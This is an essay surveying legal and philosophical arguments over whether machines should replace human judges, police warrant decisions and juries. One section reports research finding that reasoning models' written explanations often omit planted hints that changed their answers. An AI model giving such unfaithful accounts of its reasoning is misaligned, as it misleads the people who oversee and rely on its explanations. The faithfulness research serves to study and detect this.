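# Kiel Brennan-Marquez's case for human judgment of humans and its critics

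## Why state decisions should come with explanations

Kiel Brennan-Marquez is an American legal scholar who studies constitutional law, policing and evidence. He asks what legal institutions lose, if anything, when automated systems replace human decision-makers. He holds the Wallace Stevens professorship at the University of Connecticut School of Law. According to his UConn Law faculty page, *Kiel Brennan-Marquez*, he previously clerked for Shira Scheindlin, the federal judge who ruled New York City's stop-and-frisk policing unconstitutional.

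Much of his work bears on the common demand that automated decisions keep a "human in the loop", meaning a person who can influence or override what the machine decides in a particular case. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* places this person between the machine and the effect of its output on the world. Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser observe in *Strange Loops* that people give two kinds of reason for the demand. One is that a person will make the results safer or more accurate. The other is that a person's involvement serves something besides accuracy, such as legitimacy or dignity. The first kind may stop applying if machines come to err less often than the officials who supervise them. On the accuracy-first view, which gives each decision to the person or machine that makes the fewest errors, there would then be no use for the official,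 and the case for keeping one would have to rest on the second kind of reason.

Brennan-Marquez has given several reasons for having humans judge humans. He and a co-author have argued that people who judge should also be open to judgment. In UConn Law's February 2026 lecture, *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence*, he argued that mercy will be hard to automate because legal rules cannot fully explain it. He has also asked what happens when the human is there only for show. But in 2017 he started from the simpler idea that the state owes people reasons for its decisions.

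### A warrant without reasons

The argument grows out of American search law. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against unreasonable searches and seizures. Police normally need a warrant from a judge to search a home. The judge may grant it only on "probable cause", which means roughly that there are good grounds to believe the search will turn up evidence of a crime. The suspect takes no part, because a suspect who knew of the request could hide or destroy the evidence. A weaker standard, reasonable suspicion, is enough for briefer intrusions such as stopping and frisking someone in the street.

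In *Plausible Cause*, Brennan-Marquez (2017) asks what should happen when the grounds for a search warrant come from a machine. His imaginary Contraband Detector uses more than a hundred input variables to find homes likely to contain illegal weapons. At first, about 30 percent of the homes it picked out contained them. Machine learning has since raised that figure to about 80 percent, and data scientists who audited the tool expect further gains. The tool outputs only an address, 285 Court St., Apt. 2L. The officers who take the address to a judge do not know which variables produced it, so when she asks about probable cause, they can cite only the tool's record. Should she sign the warrant, and if so, why not let a program issue one whenever a new address comes up?

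Brennan-Marquez would refuse the warrant despite the eight-in-ten chance, because he thinks "probable" in "probable cause" does not mean what a statistician means by it. In the statistical sense, an inference is probable if past frequencies make it likely to be true, and one can know that without knowing why. An inference is plausible if it would explain the known facts better than its rivals do. He reads the law as requiring "plausible cause", meaning that police must say why the facts suggest wrongdoing, and a judge must be able to weigh their explanation against the best innocent one.

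Usually a plausible inference is also a likely one, so courts have seldom had to choose between plausibility and likelihood. But an inference can have one without the other. Evan, a lanky eighteen-year-old with heart palpitations, reads about Marfan's syndrome, a tissue disorder that goes with long, thin limbs. The diagnosis fits what he has noticed and he would be sensible to call a doctor, although only two or three people in 10,000 have the disease. Now suppose that eight in ten homes using ten times the average amount of electricity have turned out to house drug production. Here the inference is likely and the theory behind it is clear, yet no one could tell a drug lab from a hobbyist's computer server by the meter reading alone. Brennan-Marquez concludes that people can compare explanations only if the facts behind an inference are known, traceable and rich enough to suggest more than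 one story. The Contraband Detector does not meet these conditions.

His legal evidence is a series of Supreme Court cases. In *Ybarra v. Illinois* (1979), police had a warrant to search a tavern whose owner they suspected of dealing heroin. They also patted down the customers and found heroin on Ybarra, who had been playing pinball. The Court held that mere nearness to a suspect does not justify a search. Brennan-Marquez doubts that the ruling was just about weak evidence. He thinks Ybarra would still have won if the police had produced a study showing that 51 percent of the tavern's weekday afternoon customers had drug connections. That is a guess about a hypothetical case, but it fits the Court's long refusal to put a number on probable cause.

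The police won in *United States v. Sokolow* (1989), where agents had stopped a man who paid for his air tickets with a wad of twenty-dollar bills, spent some twenty hours flying between Honolulu and Miami for a two-day stay, checked no luggage, seemed nervous and appeared to be using a false name. Each fact had an innocent explanation, but no single innocent explanation covered them all. There might have been one if Miami had been hosting the Super Bowl that weekend.

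Brennan-Marquez's argument still allows police to use machines. A radar gun or a drug-sniffing dog also gives a signal without an explanation, and courts accept both because the officer on the spot can judge whether the signal went wrong. One court discounted a well-trained dog's alert partly because of sweltering heat. Predictive software may supply evidence in the same way if its outputs are intelligible, meaning that a human can follow and test the reasons for them. This rules out secret systems and open ones whose outputs are too complex to trace. He leaves the definition of "traceable" for later work, though much of his argument depends on it.

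### What explanations protect

Some scholars of criminal procedure, including Christopher Slobogin and Jane Bambauer, regard the distinction as an illusion. They argue that suspicion of a particular person is only a more specific generalization. An officer who stops a weaving car because the driver seems drunk relies on a statistical belief about why cars weave. Brennan-Marquez concedes that all evidence may be statistical, but he argues that suspicion is particular when the pieces of evidence fit together into an account of what happened. This answers the charge that explanations do not exist, but it does not show that they are worth a loss of accuracy, and he admits that insisting on them may make policing less precise.

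So he has to say what would justify the loss. Suppose the Detector turns out to use people's politics, religion or race, or a zip code that stands in for race. Most people would object even if those variables predicted crime well, and American courts have objected in similar cases. In *Dawson v. Delaware* (1992) the Supreme Court held that prosecutors could not use a man's membership in the Aryan Brotherhood, a white racist prison gang, as evidence of bad character at sentencing when the membership showed only his abstract beliefs. It was surely some evidence about him, but the Court wanted the state to show what it revealed about Dawson in particular. A judge can demand that only if she knows the basis for the suspicion, and a legislature that wants to forbid proxies for race must know which variables officials use.

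His next group of values concerns the rule of law. American courts strike down vague criminal laws on the grounds that people should have some notice of what they can be punished for and police should not have unchecked discretion. He imagines Lyra, whose apartment police ransack without finding anything. In one version, a supervisor tells her that they suspected a gambling ring in the building, that her apartment's layout would suit one, and that neighbors had reported streams of visitors (her brother had been throwing parties while she was away). In the other, the supervisor can tell her only that the tool picked out her home and is usually right. He allows that Lyra might well prefer the tool if her neighborhood knows police investigation mainly as a source of abuse, but only the human account gives her something to dispute.

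He worries more about police discretion. If the tool lists a thousand homes and officers are certain to get a warrant for each, they will choose among them as they please, even if eight hundred of the homes do contain weapons. This worry is fair, but requiring explanations addresses it only indirectly. Police with a thousand well-argued cases could also choose as they please. The labor of building each case is their main restraint, and a state could limit searches in other ways.

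Explanations also benefit government at large. Officials who expect to account for a decision take more care over it. Reasons show the public whom the police are pursuing. An 80 percent success rate could come from searching the homes of street criminals or the homes of people who refuse on principle to register their guns, and voters may care which. A duty to explain also pushes officials to find out why a correlation holds. If heavy coffee drinking predicted white-collar crime, a police force interested only in arrests might never notice, while others would want to know whether caffeine weakens self-control.

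These values conflict, and the last step of the paper's argument is about who should settle the conflicts. Brennan-Marquez expects machines to surpass humans in intelligence, but he argues that judging calls for prudence, a term he borrows from the constitutional theorist Alexander Bickel for the practical wisdom to decide between values when no formula ranks them. To automate the task, he says, humans would have to write such a formula beforehand, and the history of the common law suggests that they could not easily do so. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a system trained on past decisions can learn a weighting of values from the examples without anyone writing it out. The objection does not affect his point that nobody can be sure in advance which decisions about suspicion will raise these conflicts, though he grants that most raise none and that machines could in theory handle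 those.

### Selbst's reply

In *A Mild Defense of Our New Machine Overlords* (2017), the law and technology scholar Andrew Selbst accepts most of the legal half of Brennan-Marquez's argument. He is convinced that probable cause was never simple probability and that explanations are part of it. But he objects to the Contraband Detector, which he calls "a magical device".

A real system, he points out, can be open to inspection. Police can disclose where the training data came from, engineers can describe their assumptions, and a tester can change one input at a time and watch the output. The Detector's hundred variables are themselves the context that Brennan-Marquez supposes it lacks. If the model distinguishes apartments from houses, then adding "Apt. 2L" to the query will raise or lower the 80 percent estimate. In the electricity example, the estimate of a model with enough background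 data would already reflect many of the facts that separate a drug lab from a home server. On this view, weighing rival explanations is much of what a good model does when its inputs change.

Selbst then rereads *Sokolow*. In his account, the Court never asked why cash, nervousness and a short trip indicate drug trafficking; it counted suspicious facts until there were enough. If a program had combined the same facts into a probability, the Justices could have approved or rejected the result only by consulting their own sense of whether the facts pointed to drugs. For Selbst, what looks like narrative is intuition applied to correlations. Intuition can help, since a judge may know a fact that the model leaves out, such as that it was Super Bowl weekend. But a judge who adjusts for a fact the model already includes counts it twice, and people who overrule statistical formulas are wrong more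 often than not. Machines can also process more information, and Selbst says they lack human bias, though that claim is in tension with his own warning that data are never neutral.

His most useful objection is that a demand for "an explanation" is incomplete until someone says what question the explanation should answer. When police rely on an anonymous tip, courts look for signs that the tip is reliable, not for the tipster's whole train of thought. For a machine, those signs would be its record on past cases and the results of an audit. If the concern is race, a tester can vary race and its proxies while holding everything else constant. He finds no Fourth Amendment concern that requires an account of the entire model. He also has the stronger argument about notice. The rule against vague laws exists so that people can know which acts are crimes, whereas a list of innocent acts that merely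 look suspicious would frighten people out of doing them.

This objection defeats the suggestion that a complex model is beyond scrutiny, and with it the blanket ban on systems too complicated to trace. The values that Brennan-Marquez lists can mostly be turned into the kind of audit questions Selbst wants. But a judge who reads a full account of why the police suspect Lyra may notice a problem that no auditor thought to ask about. Selbst partly concedes this, since he too would keep judges, at least until someone builds a computer equivalent to a human mind, in case the machine has missed a fact or its results affect values that its designers never considered.

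### Machines that write reasons

Both men were writing about machines that output a number or an address. A language model can produce a page of argument about visitors and floor plans, including the best innocent explanation and a rebuttal to it. If the state owes an explanation for its decisions, such a model seems able to provide one.

Whether a model can explain its decisions depends partly on what researchers call faithfulness, which *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) defines as whether a model's stated reasoning reflects the process that produced its answer. That reasoning is usually a "chain of thought", the working a model writes out before answering. The paper reviews experiments in which researchers planted a bias in the question, for instance by suggesting a wrong answer or reordering the multiple-choice options. The models' answers shifted, but their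 stated reasons did not mention the bias. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that Chen and colleagues (2025) found the same fault in newer "reasoning" models, which are trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. These models acknowledged relying on a planted hint less than 20 percent of the time.

Other results are more encouraging. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models of the older type, though it covered only one kind of hint on one benchmark. Faithfulness also varies with the task. Models tend to reason faithfully when they need the written steps to get the answer, according to work that *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews, but they can also keep writing long after they have reached an answer. It is unclear whether size helps, since *Legibility is Not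 Interpretability* and *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* give opposite summaries of the early experiments. The problem may be partly fixable. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, describes a test that changes the factors listed as decisive in a model's explanation and checks whether its answer changes accordingly. Developers could use the same measure in training. This is close to what Selbst proposed for the Detector, but applied to the written reasons.

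For warrants, how much this matters depends on which value is at stake. Brennan-Marquez describes the case law as asking whether police have articulated, or could have articulated, a convincing theory of wrongdoing. If the facts are true, a judge can weigh such a theory against the innocent alternative regardless of who wrote it or what prompted it, so an unfaithful explanation might be enough. But it would be useless for finding out whether race or religion drove the choice of target. The planted-hint experiments show this failure, since the model's stated reasons omit an improper influence on its answer. Human officers also give reasons that hide what influenced them. In the New York litigation, Judge Scheindlin found that "furtive movements", a standard reason on the police forms, was often a proxy for race in practice, and that 36 percent of the forms named no suspected crime. Written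 reasons from either source need checking against conduct, though a model is at least easier to run again with one fact changed.

Amin Ebrahimi Afrouzi, a fellow at Yale Law School, thinks that more faithful explanations would not help. In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (2024), Afrouzi imagines two perfect predictors of human judges. A Martian physicist works out from the position of every particle what a human judge would have written, word for word. A "syntax monster" does the same from statistical patterns in texts. Both order Tom to pay Chris ten shillings. But if Tom asks why, the honest answer is about particles or word patterns, and he could reasonably refuse to take it seriously. Afrouzi argues that a judgment must rest on a reason that at least tries to justify it, while AI outputs rest on correlations, however good the AI gets. The law professor Eugene Volokh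 had proposed that an AI judge need only offer persuasive reasons for its ruling, whether or not they explain how it reached that ruling. Afrouzi replies that a justification found afterwards is not the basis of the decision, and that in hard cases with no single right answer, the outcome is right partly because of how the court reached it.

Afrouzi requires only an attempt at justification, and even a judge who mechanically applies a rule makes one, since "the rule says so" counts. A standard this low makes it harder to see why every possible AI must fail. If a model needs its written steps to reach an answer, and one of those steps applies a rule, the rule appears to have helped produce the answer. Afrouzi would say that the underlying process is still correlation. But when critics say that human reasoning is only neurons underneath, he answers that they have confused two levels of description,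 and a defender of AI can give him the same answer. To rule out that reply, he claims that computation reduces to its circuits while human reasoning does not reduce to the brain. This is a large claim about minds, though he says his paper assumes nothing about how brains work.

He says juries trouble him more because they give no reasons and deliberate in secret, and he allows that he may have to limit his argument to trials without them. Selbst had noted the same exception, along with a 2017 ruling that lets courts look behind a verdict when a juror relied on racial stereotypes or animus to convict. American law therefore already accepts unexplained verdicts in some of its most serious cases, though that ruling lets courts investigate one specific question about them.

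## Why those who judge should be open to judgment

Brennan-Marquez returned to machine judgment two years later in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), written with Stephen Henderson, a scholar of criminal procedure at the University of Oklahoma. The paper defends human judgment on the basis of who makes the decision, regardless of the reasons given. It takes the jury as its model, even though a jury that convicts without giving reasons is an awkward case for anyone who thinks the state owes people explanations.

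They start by conceding that one argument for human judges, that a person will catch a machine's errors, is plausible for now but will "wear thin" as the technology improves. So they suppose that machines have become more accurate and consistent than human judges, and ask whether anything would still be wrong with letting machines judge.

Brennan-Marquez objects to machine judgment because it lacks role-reversibility. In a democracy, he argues, whoever judges should be vulnerable to judgment in turn, and the two parties could, in some meaningful sense, have changed places. A juror could have been the defendant, and the defendant could have been on the jury. Machine judgment rules out both possibilities, because nobody can put a machine on trial and, once the state reserves the job of judging for machines, no defendant could have held it.

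The idea comes from Aristotle, who described democratic citizens as ruling and being ruled in turn. In *Rule by Automation*, the philosophers Sparks and Jayaram (2022) trace its usual modern defense to Philip Pettit, who sees it as a check on power because people who will live under their own decisions have a motive to avoid harsh ones. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson require only that the judge and the defendant could have swapped places, even if they never do. But it is not enough for the judge to imagine being on trial, since a compassionate king could do that too.

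The authors attribute part of the value of role-reversibility to the judge's attitude. Someone who could have been the defendant has reason to feel how grave the decision is, in the spirit of "there but for the grace of God". Frank Pasquale, who reviewed the article favorably for Jotwell, a journal of short reviews of legal scholarship, emphasizes this point most. He writes that a litigant deserves a hearing from someone who can viscerally understand the boredom and violence of prison, or the need that follows a loss of benefits. But if feeling that gravity mattered only because it led to more careful decisions, a sufficiently careful machine would do. The authors say role-reversibility has value even if it doesn't improve accuracy, so they need another argument.

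Brennan-Marquez and Henderson find the reason in self-authorship, the democratic idea that citizens can see the law as a constraint they impose on themselves. Theorists usually apply this idea to making rules. I may dislike a tax and still see it as ours, because I had a vote and so did everyone else. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson extend the idea to applying rules. The person who convicts should be able to see the decision as a limit "we" have set for ourselves, though someone else happens to have run into it this time, and the person convicted should be able to see the process as one "we" carry out, though someone else happens to be doing so this time. Citizens who await a machine's verdict, by contrast, stand outside the process, like people waiting on an oracle.

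If twelve jurors convict a defendant of burglary, and a machine given the same evidence would have convicted too, the defendant serves the same sentence either way. On the authors' view, only the jury's verdict is a democratic act, because only the jurors belong to the "we" that the law binds. A machine's statement that "we have decided to impose this on ourselves" would therefore be false.

The authors treat role-reversibility as one good among several and accept that a large enough gain in accuracy might outweigh it. They do not settle which decisions require it. They also leave room for nonhuman judges, saying that the legal system will be ready for robot jurors when it has robot defendants. It is less clear what would make a robot a defendant. American prosecutors can already charge corporations, but few people would want a corporation on a jury. A robot juror would have to be able to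 suffer from a verdict, and an indictment alone would not show that it could. Pasquale doubts that anyone could truly punish a robot, which might look remorseful on its way to jail without minding the loss of liberty.

### Could the defendant have been a juror?

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson say that role-reversibility explains some of the criminal jury's core features and is among the best reasons for keeping it. They do not say that anyone invented the jury for that purpose, at least not in any strong sense. In their account, jurors respond to the act of judging "as humans, not as officials". Even when a judge sitting alone would have reached the same verdict, the jury makes the system acknowledge the human burden of judgment.

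Federal jury rules partly support this. According to U.S. Courts' *Juror Qualifications, Exemptions and Excuses*, courts draw jurors at random from a database of local residents in which each county's share of names matches its share of registered voters. The rules also bar local police officers and full-time elected officials from federal juries, even if they want to serve, which suits a body whose members are meant to judge as ordinary people.

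But the same rules cause trouble for the second half of the condition. A federal juror must be a US citizen. People facing a felony charge that carries more than a year in prison cannot serve, and neither can people with a felony conviction, unless they have regained their civil rights or never lost them. The bar on pending charges matters least, because it is temporary and the authors ask only whether the defendant could have been a juror if things had gone differently. The other two bars are more serious problems. A noncitizen on trial for robbery could not have been on the jury, whatever the result of the draw. Laws on criminal records often exclude the people most familiar with being judged. Prison Policy Initiative's *Rigging the jury* reports that these laws keep more than twenty million people off American juries, and that Black and Latino people are overrepresented among them. Every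 state has such laws, and in Arizona a second felony conviction makes the exclusion permanent.

A defender can reply that role-reversibility is an ideal and that these exclusions are a reason to reform the jury. That is fair, and it gives the idea some use outside debates about AI. But it is unclear what "could have been" means. If it means that the defendant was eligible for the jury, millions of defendants fall outside the "we" today. If it means only that the defendant might have been born a citizen or might have stayed out of trouble, nearly any two people are role-reversible, including a subject and a hereditary monarch. The authors need a meaning between these two. They concede that professional judges are less reversible than jurors, which suggests that they see reversibility as a matter of degree. In that case, a machine is at the far end of a scale on which many human officials also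 score badly.

Juries don't explain their verdicts, which raises a different problem, since Brennan-Marquez had wanted police to explain even a search. The two positions are consistent if explanations and role-reversibility protect different things, but then neither can replace the other. A machine that gave excellent reasons would still not be open to judgment itself, and jurors, who are, may convict for reasons they would be embarrassed to give.

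Afrouzi sketches some ways to fit juries into his theory of judgment. One is to say that juries settle facts, and that only questions of law need a justifying reason. Another is to say that each juror has such a reason, though it stays secret and may differ from other jurors' reasons. He is not sure that either works, and he notes that the first would allow AI jurors, since a correlation can be a good basis for a finding of fact. His argument therefore protects the jury from automation less than any other part of a trial, whereas Brennan-Marquez and Henderson think the jury is the part most worth protecting.

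A mock trial in North Carolina illustrates the stakes of this dispute. In October 2025, UNC School of Law had ChatGPT, Claude and Grok act as jurors in a fictional robbery case. Joseph Kennedy, a law professor there, had based it on a real juvenile case he once defended. The defendant was a 17-year-old Black student at a school where one student in ten was Black. Prosecutors argued that, by standing where he did, he had helped another student commit the robbery. Law students argued both sides, and the organizers gave the models the testimony as text. After several rounds of deliberation, all three models voted to acquit. In the real case, a judge had convicted the defendant and an appeals court had upheld the conviction.

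One acquittal cannot show that the models are better judges of guilt, and the real case had no jury to compare them with. Even if the models were right, role-reversibility would still count against them, though the boy might reasonably answer that he would take the acquittal. In other cases, however, he might lose the protection of jurors who can refuse to convict even when the evidence proves guilt, a power known as nullification. Eisha Jain, another law professor at the school, raised this concern, doubting that an AI would ever ask why the matter was a criminal case at all. Nullification is the most concrete form of self-authorship, because people who refuse to apply a law are taking responsibility for it. But all-white juries in the segregated South also used this power to acquit white men who had killed Black people, many of whom had no chance of serving on a jury themselves.

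### Leaving the application to machines

Someone can accept self-authorship and still ask why it should extend to individual cases, since citizens could set the rules through their representatives and leave machines to apply them. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson associate this objection with Coglianese and Lehr's *Regulating by Robot* (2017), which concludes that American agencies could, for the most part, lawfully hand decisions to machine-learning systems.

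The Supreme Court has called it "obnoxious" for the government to delegate lawmaking to private parties, and the chief danger is that private parties have interests of their own. Coglianese and Lehr point out in *Adjudicating by Algorithm, Regulating by Robot*, a summary of their work in The Regulatory Review, that an algorithm has no such interests. Officials must also write down its goal mathematically, as an objective function. Coglianese later went further in *Administrative Law in the Automated State* and suggested that algorithms may prove "more faithful agents of democratic institutions". If a benefits officer has private prejudices, they interfere with applying the citizens' own rules, and a well-designed program would apply those rules without the officer.

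Brennan-Marquez and Henderson reply that this "proves too much". If humans only need to choose the goal, machines could write the rules as well as apply them. A country could vote once to promote the general welfare, leave everything else to software, and still count as self-governing.

This kind of reply works only on people who reject the conclusion, and Coglianese and Lehr accept part of it. They use "regulating by robot" to mean letting an algorithm choose which of many possible rules an agency will put into law, and they think this might be essential for overseeing high-speed securities trading. They would presumably not accept software in place of Congress, but they can give a reason, which is that the more a goal leaves open, the less the humans who chose it have decided.

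That answer saves their position, but it also restores part of what the reply was meant to defend. A red-light camera applies a rule that leaves almost nothing open, so whoever wrote the rule has already decided the driver's case, and it is hard to see what a human on the spot would add to self-government. But "reasonable doubt" and "unreasonable search" leave a great deal open, and a person who applies them partly decides what they mean. If citizens ought to make the rules, they have some claim to make those decisions too. The reply therefore has force against automating vague standards, but it fails against automating clear rules.

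Afrouzi draws a similar distinction, but it does not quite hold. He says that a traffic light makes no legal demand. The law demands that drivers stop when the light is red, and the light is only part of that demand, whereas an AI judge would make demands of its own. But a legislature could give any AI judge the same legal role as a traffic light. It would only have to enact that anyone the system classes as a fraud must repay the benefit. The two cases differ in how much judgment the device takes over, and by that measure the fraud system is much closer to a judge.

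Coglianese and Lehr were also writing about the daily work of agencies, such as benefit claims and licenses, and said that others had already given crime and national security plenty of attention. Their argument could be right for most of that daily work but not for a murder trial.

### If role-reversibility is only a means

Eight months before his article on the syntax monster, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) challenged the 2019 argument directly in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*. He grants that role-reversibility is necessary for democratic government when the judges are human. But he calls it a formal ideal that serves substantive ends, and he argues that AI judges might achieve those ends without it. More generally, when a new technology arrives, people should check separately for a form and for the end it was meant to secure, because one may now exist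 without the other.

If the point of subjecting rulers to their own laws, as in Pettit's defense of taking turns, is to stop them from favoring themselves, then a judge with no self to favor does not need that restraint. Similarly, to the extent that a sense of gravity matters because it makes judges careful, a judge that is careful without it may not need it.

Self-authorship is harder to treat this way, since its defenders regard it as an end. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, call role-reversibility a "deontic reason" for human judgment, meaning one that holds whether or not it leads to better results, though they also connect it with mercy. If a poll could always predict the result of a vote, abolishing elections and installing the predicted winner would change no outcome and save a lot of money, but most democrats would still object.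 If they are right to object, the act of deciding has some value apart from the decision, and Afrouzi's distinction does not explain that value away. But a trial is held to find out whether one person did something, not what millions of people want, so it is less obvious that a community must answer the question itself.

In the 2024 article, Afrouzi also doubts that judges must belong to the community they judge. Ian Kerr and Carissima Mathen had argued that the capacity to judge depends on membership, and he responds that colonial judges were able to decide cases as outsiders. This is a sound answer to a claim about capacity, but the example is a poor one to use against role-reversibility, because rule by outsiders was among the things people under colonial courts most resented.

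### Is it more equal to have no human judge?

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson assume that equality favors a human judge, but Sparks and Jayaram argue that it may favor the machine. They begin with Pettit's account of freedom, on which a person is dominated, and so unfree, when someone else has the power to interfere at will in that person's choices. A slave whose kind master never interferes is still dominated, because the lack of interference depends on the master staying kind. Free people can look others in the eye without fear or deference, which Pettit calls the eyeball test.

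The rule of law reduces domination by binding officials to rules, but people must apply those rules, and they have discretion. Pettit thinks discretion is harmless under certain conditions, including that citizens share control of the law equally, can contest decisions, and have good grounds to trust the officials. Sparks and Jayaram are unconvinced. They say that police who may search anyone on "reasonable suspicion" could meet all the conditions, and a person whom an officer has just searched would still feel subject to that officer's will. An automated system has no will or moods, and nobody needs to flatter it. The philosopher Niko Kolodny has made a similar point in favor of old laws, arguing that the people who wrote them are dead and so cannot be anyone's social superiors. Sparks and Jayaram add that a machine cannot be anyone's social superior either.

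One worry is that an automated system just carries out the will of whoever built it. Pasquale observes that authoritarian governments are among the keenest users of automated judgment, and he contrasts their "rule by law" with the rule of law. Sparks and Jayaram reply that even a self-serving rule is better when officials fix it in advance than when they make it up case by case, because people can at least plan around it. But they agree that this is not enough, since a bank's loan algorithm may serve only the bankers. For automation to reduce domination, elected representatives or their delegates must put the system in place, it must use only factors that everyone can accept, and citizens must be able to challenge the results. If a human hears the challenge, some discretion returns, so they suggest that a state might automate appeals too.

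This works best for systems that apply fixed criteria. People could not plan around a model's decisions about what counts as reasonable suspicion as they can plan around a speed limit, even though the model has no will of its own. Some of Pettit's fellow republicans deny that domination requires a dominator. Dorothea Gädeke, for example, locates it in arrangements that give some people a lower standing than others. If she is right, replacing an official with a program does not by itself end domination, because the program could consistently apply the rules of a caste system.

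Sparks and Jayaram admit to a "profound sense of unease" about a machine sending someone to prison, even justly. They consider whether role-reversibility could explain this unease and find the 2019 version insufficient. A society could pick a few children at random to be rulers for life, with wide discretion over the law. Everyone could have been either a ruler or a subject, but it would be strange to call the rulers' decisions democratic. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could answer that such a society has only a little reversibility, since nobody changes places after the draw. But that answer would also count against most human officials who apply the law today.

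So Sparks and Jayaram offer another reading, on which equality requires more than the absence of masters. Citizens and the people who hold power over them must also judge each other, a relationship Sparks and Jayaram call moral-evaluative role-reversibility. The judge evaluates the defendant, and the defendant can blame or resent the judge, who is a person capable of feeling that blame or resentment. Members of a low caste lack this standing, because it is not considered their place to reproach those ranked above them. On this reading, judge and defendant exchange the roles of evaluator and evaluated in every case, and nobody has to imagine a different life.

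People can criticize a machine, but blaming it makes little sense, and blaming its designers is often unsatisfying because they can say they never foresaw the case. Sparks and Jayaram compare this to dealing with a clerk who has no discretion, where a person has much to complain about but nobody to hold responsible. They are unsure how much it matters that nobody can be held responsible, since a society differs from a marriage and might manage with criticism alone.

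Their version handles the hard cases better. A noncitizen or a person with a felony record can resent an unfair judge as well as anyone can, and a judge who serves for life is still open to reproach. But their version offers much weaker support for the jury. Jurors keep their reasons to themselves and go home when the trial ends, so a defendant will find them harder to blame for the verdict than almost any other court official.

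## Accuracy, equal treatment and mercy

A defendant facing years in prison may care less about who could have sat on the jury than about whether the verdict is right. In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), Eugene Volokh likewise argues that people should choose between human and artificial judges by comparing their decisions, however they were reached. He thinks that a program that writes good judicial opinions should be used whether or not anyone calls it intelligent, just as doctors should use a program that diagnoses diseases reliably enough.

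Volokh proposes to compare programs with human judges using the Modified John Henry Test, named after the folk hero who raced a steam drill. A program and perhaps ten average professionals perform the same tasks, and a panel of experts grades the work without knowing who did what. The program passes if it matches the average, because it would replace average judges, not the best ones. On questions of law, the panel grades opinions by whether they persuade. Volokh reasons that a program able to write a persuasive brief for either side could become a judge by comparing its own briefs and picking the stronger. He argues that experts who are consistently persuaded that its rulings are correct cannot reasonably call it a bad judge.

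Researchers at Stanford have since run a similar test. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Law Professors prefer AI* (2026), sixteen American law professors wrote 40 questions typical of contracts courses. They then graded answers without knowing whether a model or another professor had written them, and rated the models' answers higher.

Answering a student's question is easier than deciding a case. It is also risky to have a program search for the most persuasive opinion, because it will find whatever persuades the panel, including clever but wrong arguments. Volokh applies the persuasion test only to law and would test findings of fact differently, but an opinion can also mislead experts about the law.

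### Fewer errors

Bail decisions offer a firmer measure, because it later becomes clear whether a released defendant came back to court. *The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy* (Winter, 2022) relies on a 2018 study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues. They used records of 758,027 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013 to train an algorithm that combines many small decision trees. It used the current charge, the criminal record and other facts available to the judge to predict who would miss court or be re-arrested. They then tested it on more than 100,000 other cases.

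In their simulations, the city could have cut missed court dates and re-arrests by 14.4 to 24.7 percent while jailing the same number of people, or jailed 18.5 to 41.9 percent fewer people with no rise in crime. The algorithm could reduce crime and racial disparities at the same time, and a national dataset gave similar results. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein says the judges erred because they gave too much weight to the current charge. They were too lenient with high-risk people accused of minor offenses and too harsh with low-risk people accused of serious ones.

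These simulations use old records and depend on estimates of what jailed defendants would have done if released, which nobody can observe. They also compare judges with an algorithm on the outcomes the algorithm predicts. A judge who releases a father so that he can keep his job may be accepting a higher risk on purpose, but that decision would count as a mistake in a tally of prediction errors. Even so, anyone who prefers the judge has to justify jailing thousands of people for no gain in safety.

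Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, went looking for a justification and came back without one. European data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, to avoid significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that a risk score could not be the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender could safely live under supervision in the community. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Huq examines four possible grounds for such a right:

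- humans might be more accurate across the whole population;
- people have an interest in taking part in decisions about them and offering reasons;
- machine decisions might be badly reasoned or insufficiently individual;
- automation might harm society more widely, for instance by shifting power.

He finds that none of them supports a general right to a human decision, and he notes that human decisions can lead to worse results. Flint, Michigan, had a machine-learning tool that was very good at finding defective water pipes. Under community pressure, the city went back to having people choose and found far fewer.

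Huq would instead give people a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", with protections for due process, privacy and equality. He is wary even of letting everyone appeal to a human. In Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?*, he imagines wealthy parents challenging low grades that were correct. If human reviewers wrongly raise those grades, the appeals produce more errors than they remove, so he wants reviewers to look at how the whole system performs.

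Huq's conclusion conflicts with Brennan-Marquez's case less than it first appears to. Huq is writing about decisions that officials make in bulk and with plenty of past data, which excludes many matters that now go to trial. He would also keep machines out of decisions that involve "ethical or otherwise morally charged judgments". He considers predictions made for sentencing suitable for machines, but how much someone deserves to suffer is a highly morally charged question.

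### Equal treatment

People who have done the same thing should also get the same treatment, and human judges don't reliably provide it. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), which compares models with people on legal questions, found far more disagreement among the people. It also cites research in which the share of favorable parole rulings fell over a session and rebounded after a meal break, though critics have attributed part of that pattern to the order of the cases.

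But models do not always agree either. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which five AI systems were asked whether to break a contract when a better offer came along and the other side could be fully compensated. In the baseline condition, GPT-5 recommended breach every time and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9 percent of the time. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) found that changing the format of a question could lead a model to a very different interpretation. A court system could avoid these differences by using one model and one form of question for everybody, but whoever chose them would have decided a good deal about the cases in advance.

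Treating groups equally is a separate problem, and the field of algorithmic fairness developed to address it. Its researchers measure how a system's results differ between groups and adjust the system to narrow the gap, for example by removing a variable, correcting the training data or changing the score at which someone counts as high-risk. Their best-known case is COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that the tool's false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders it had flagged as high-risk, was nearly twice as high for Black defendants as for white ones.

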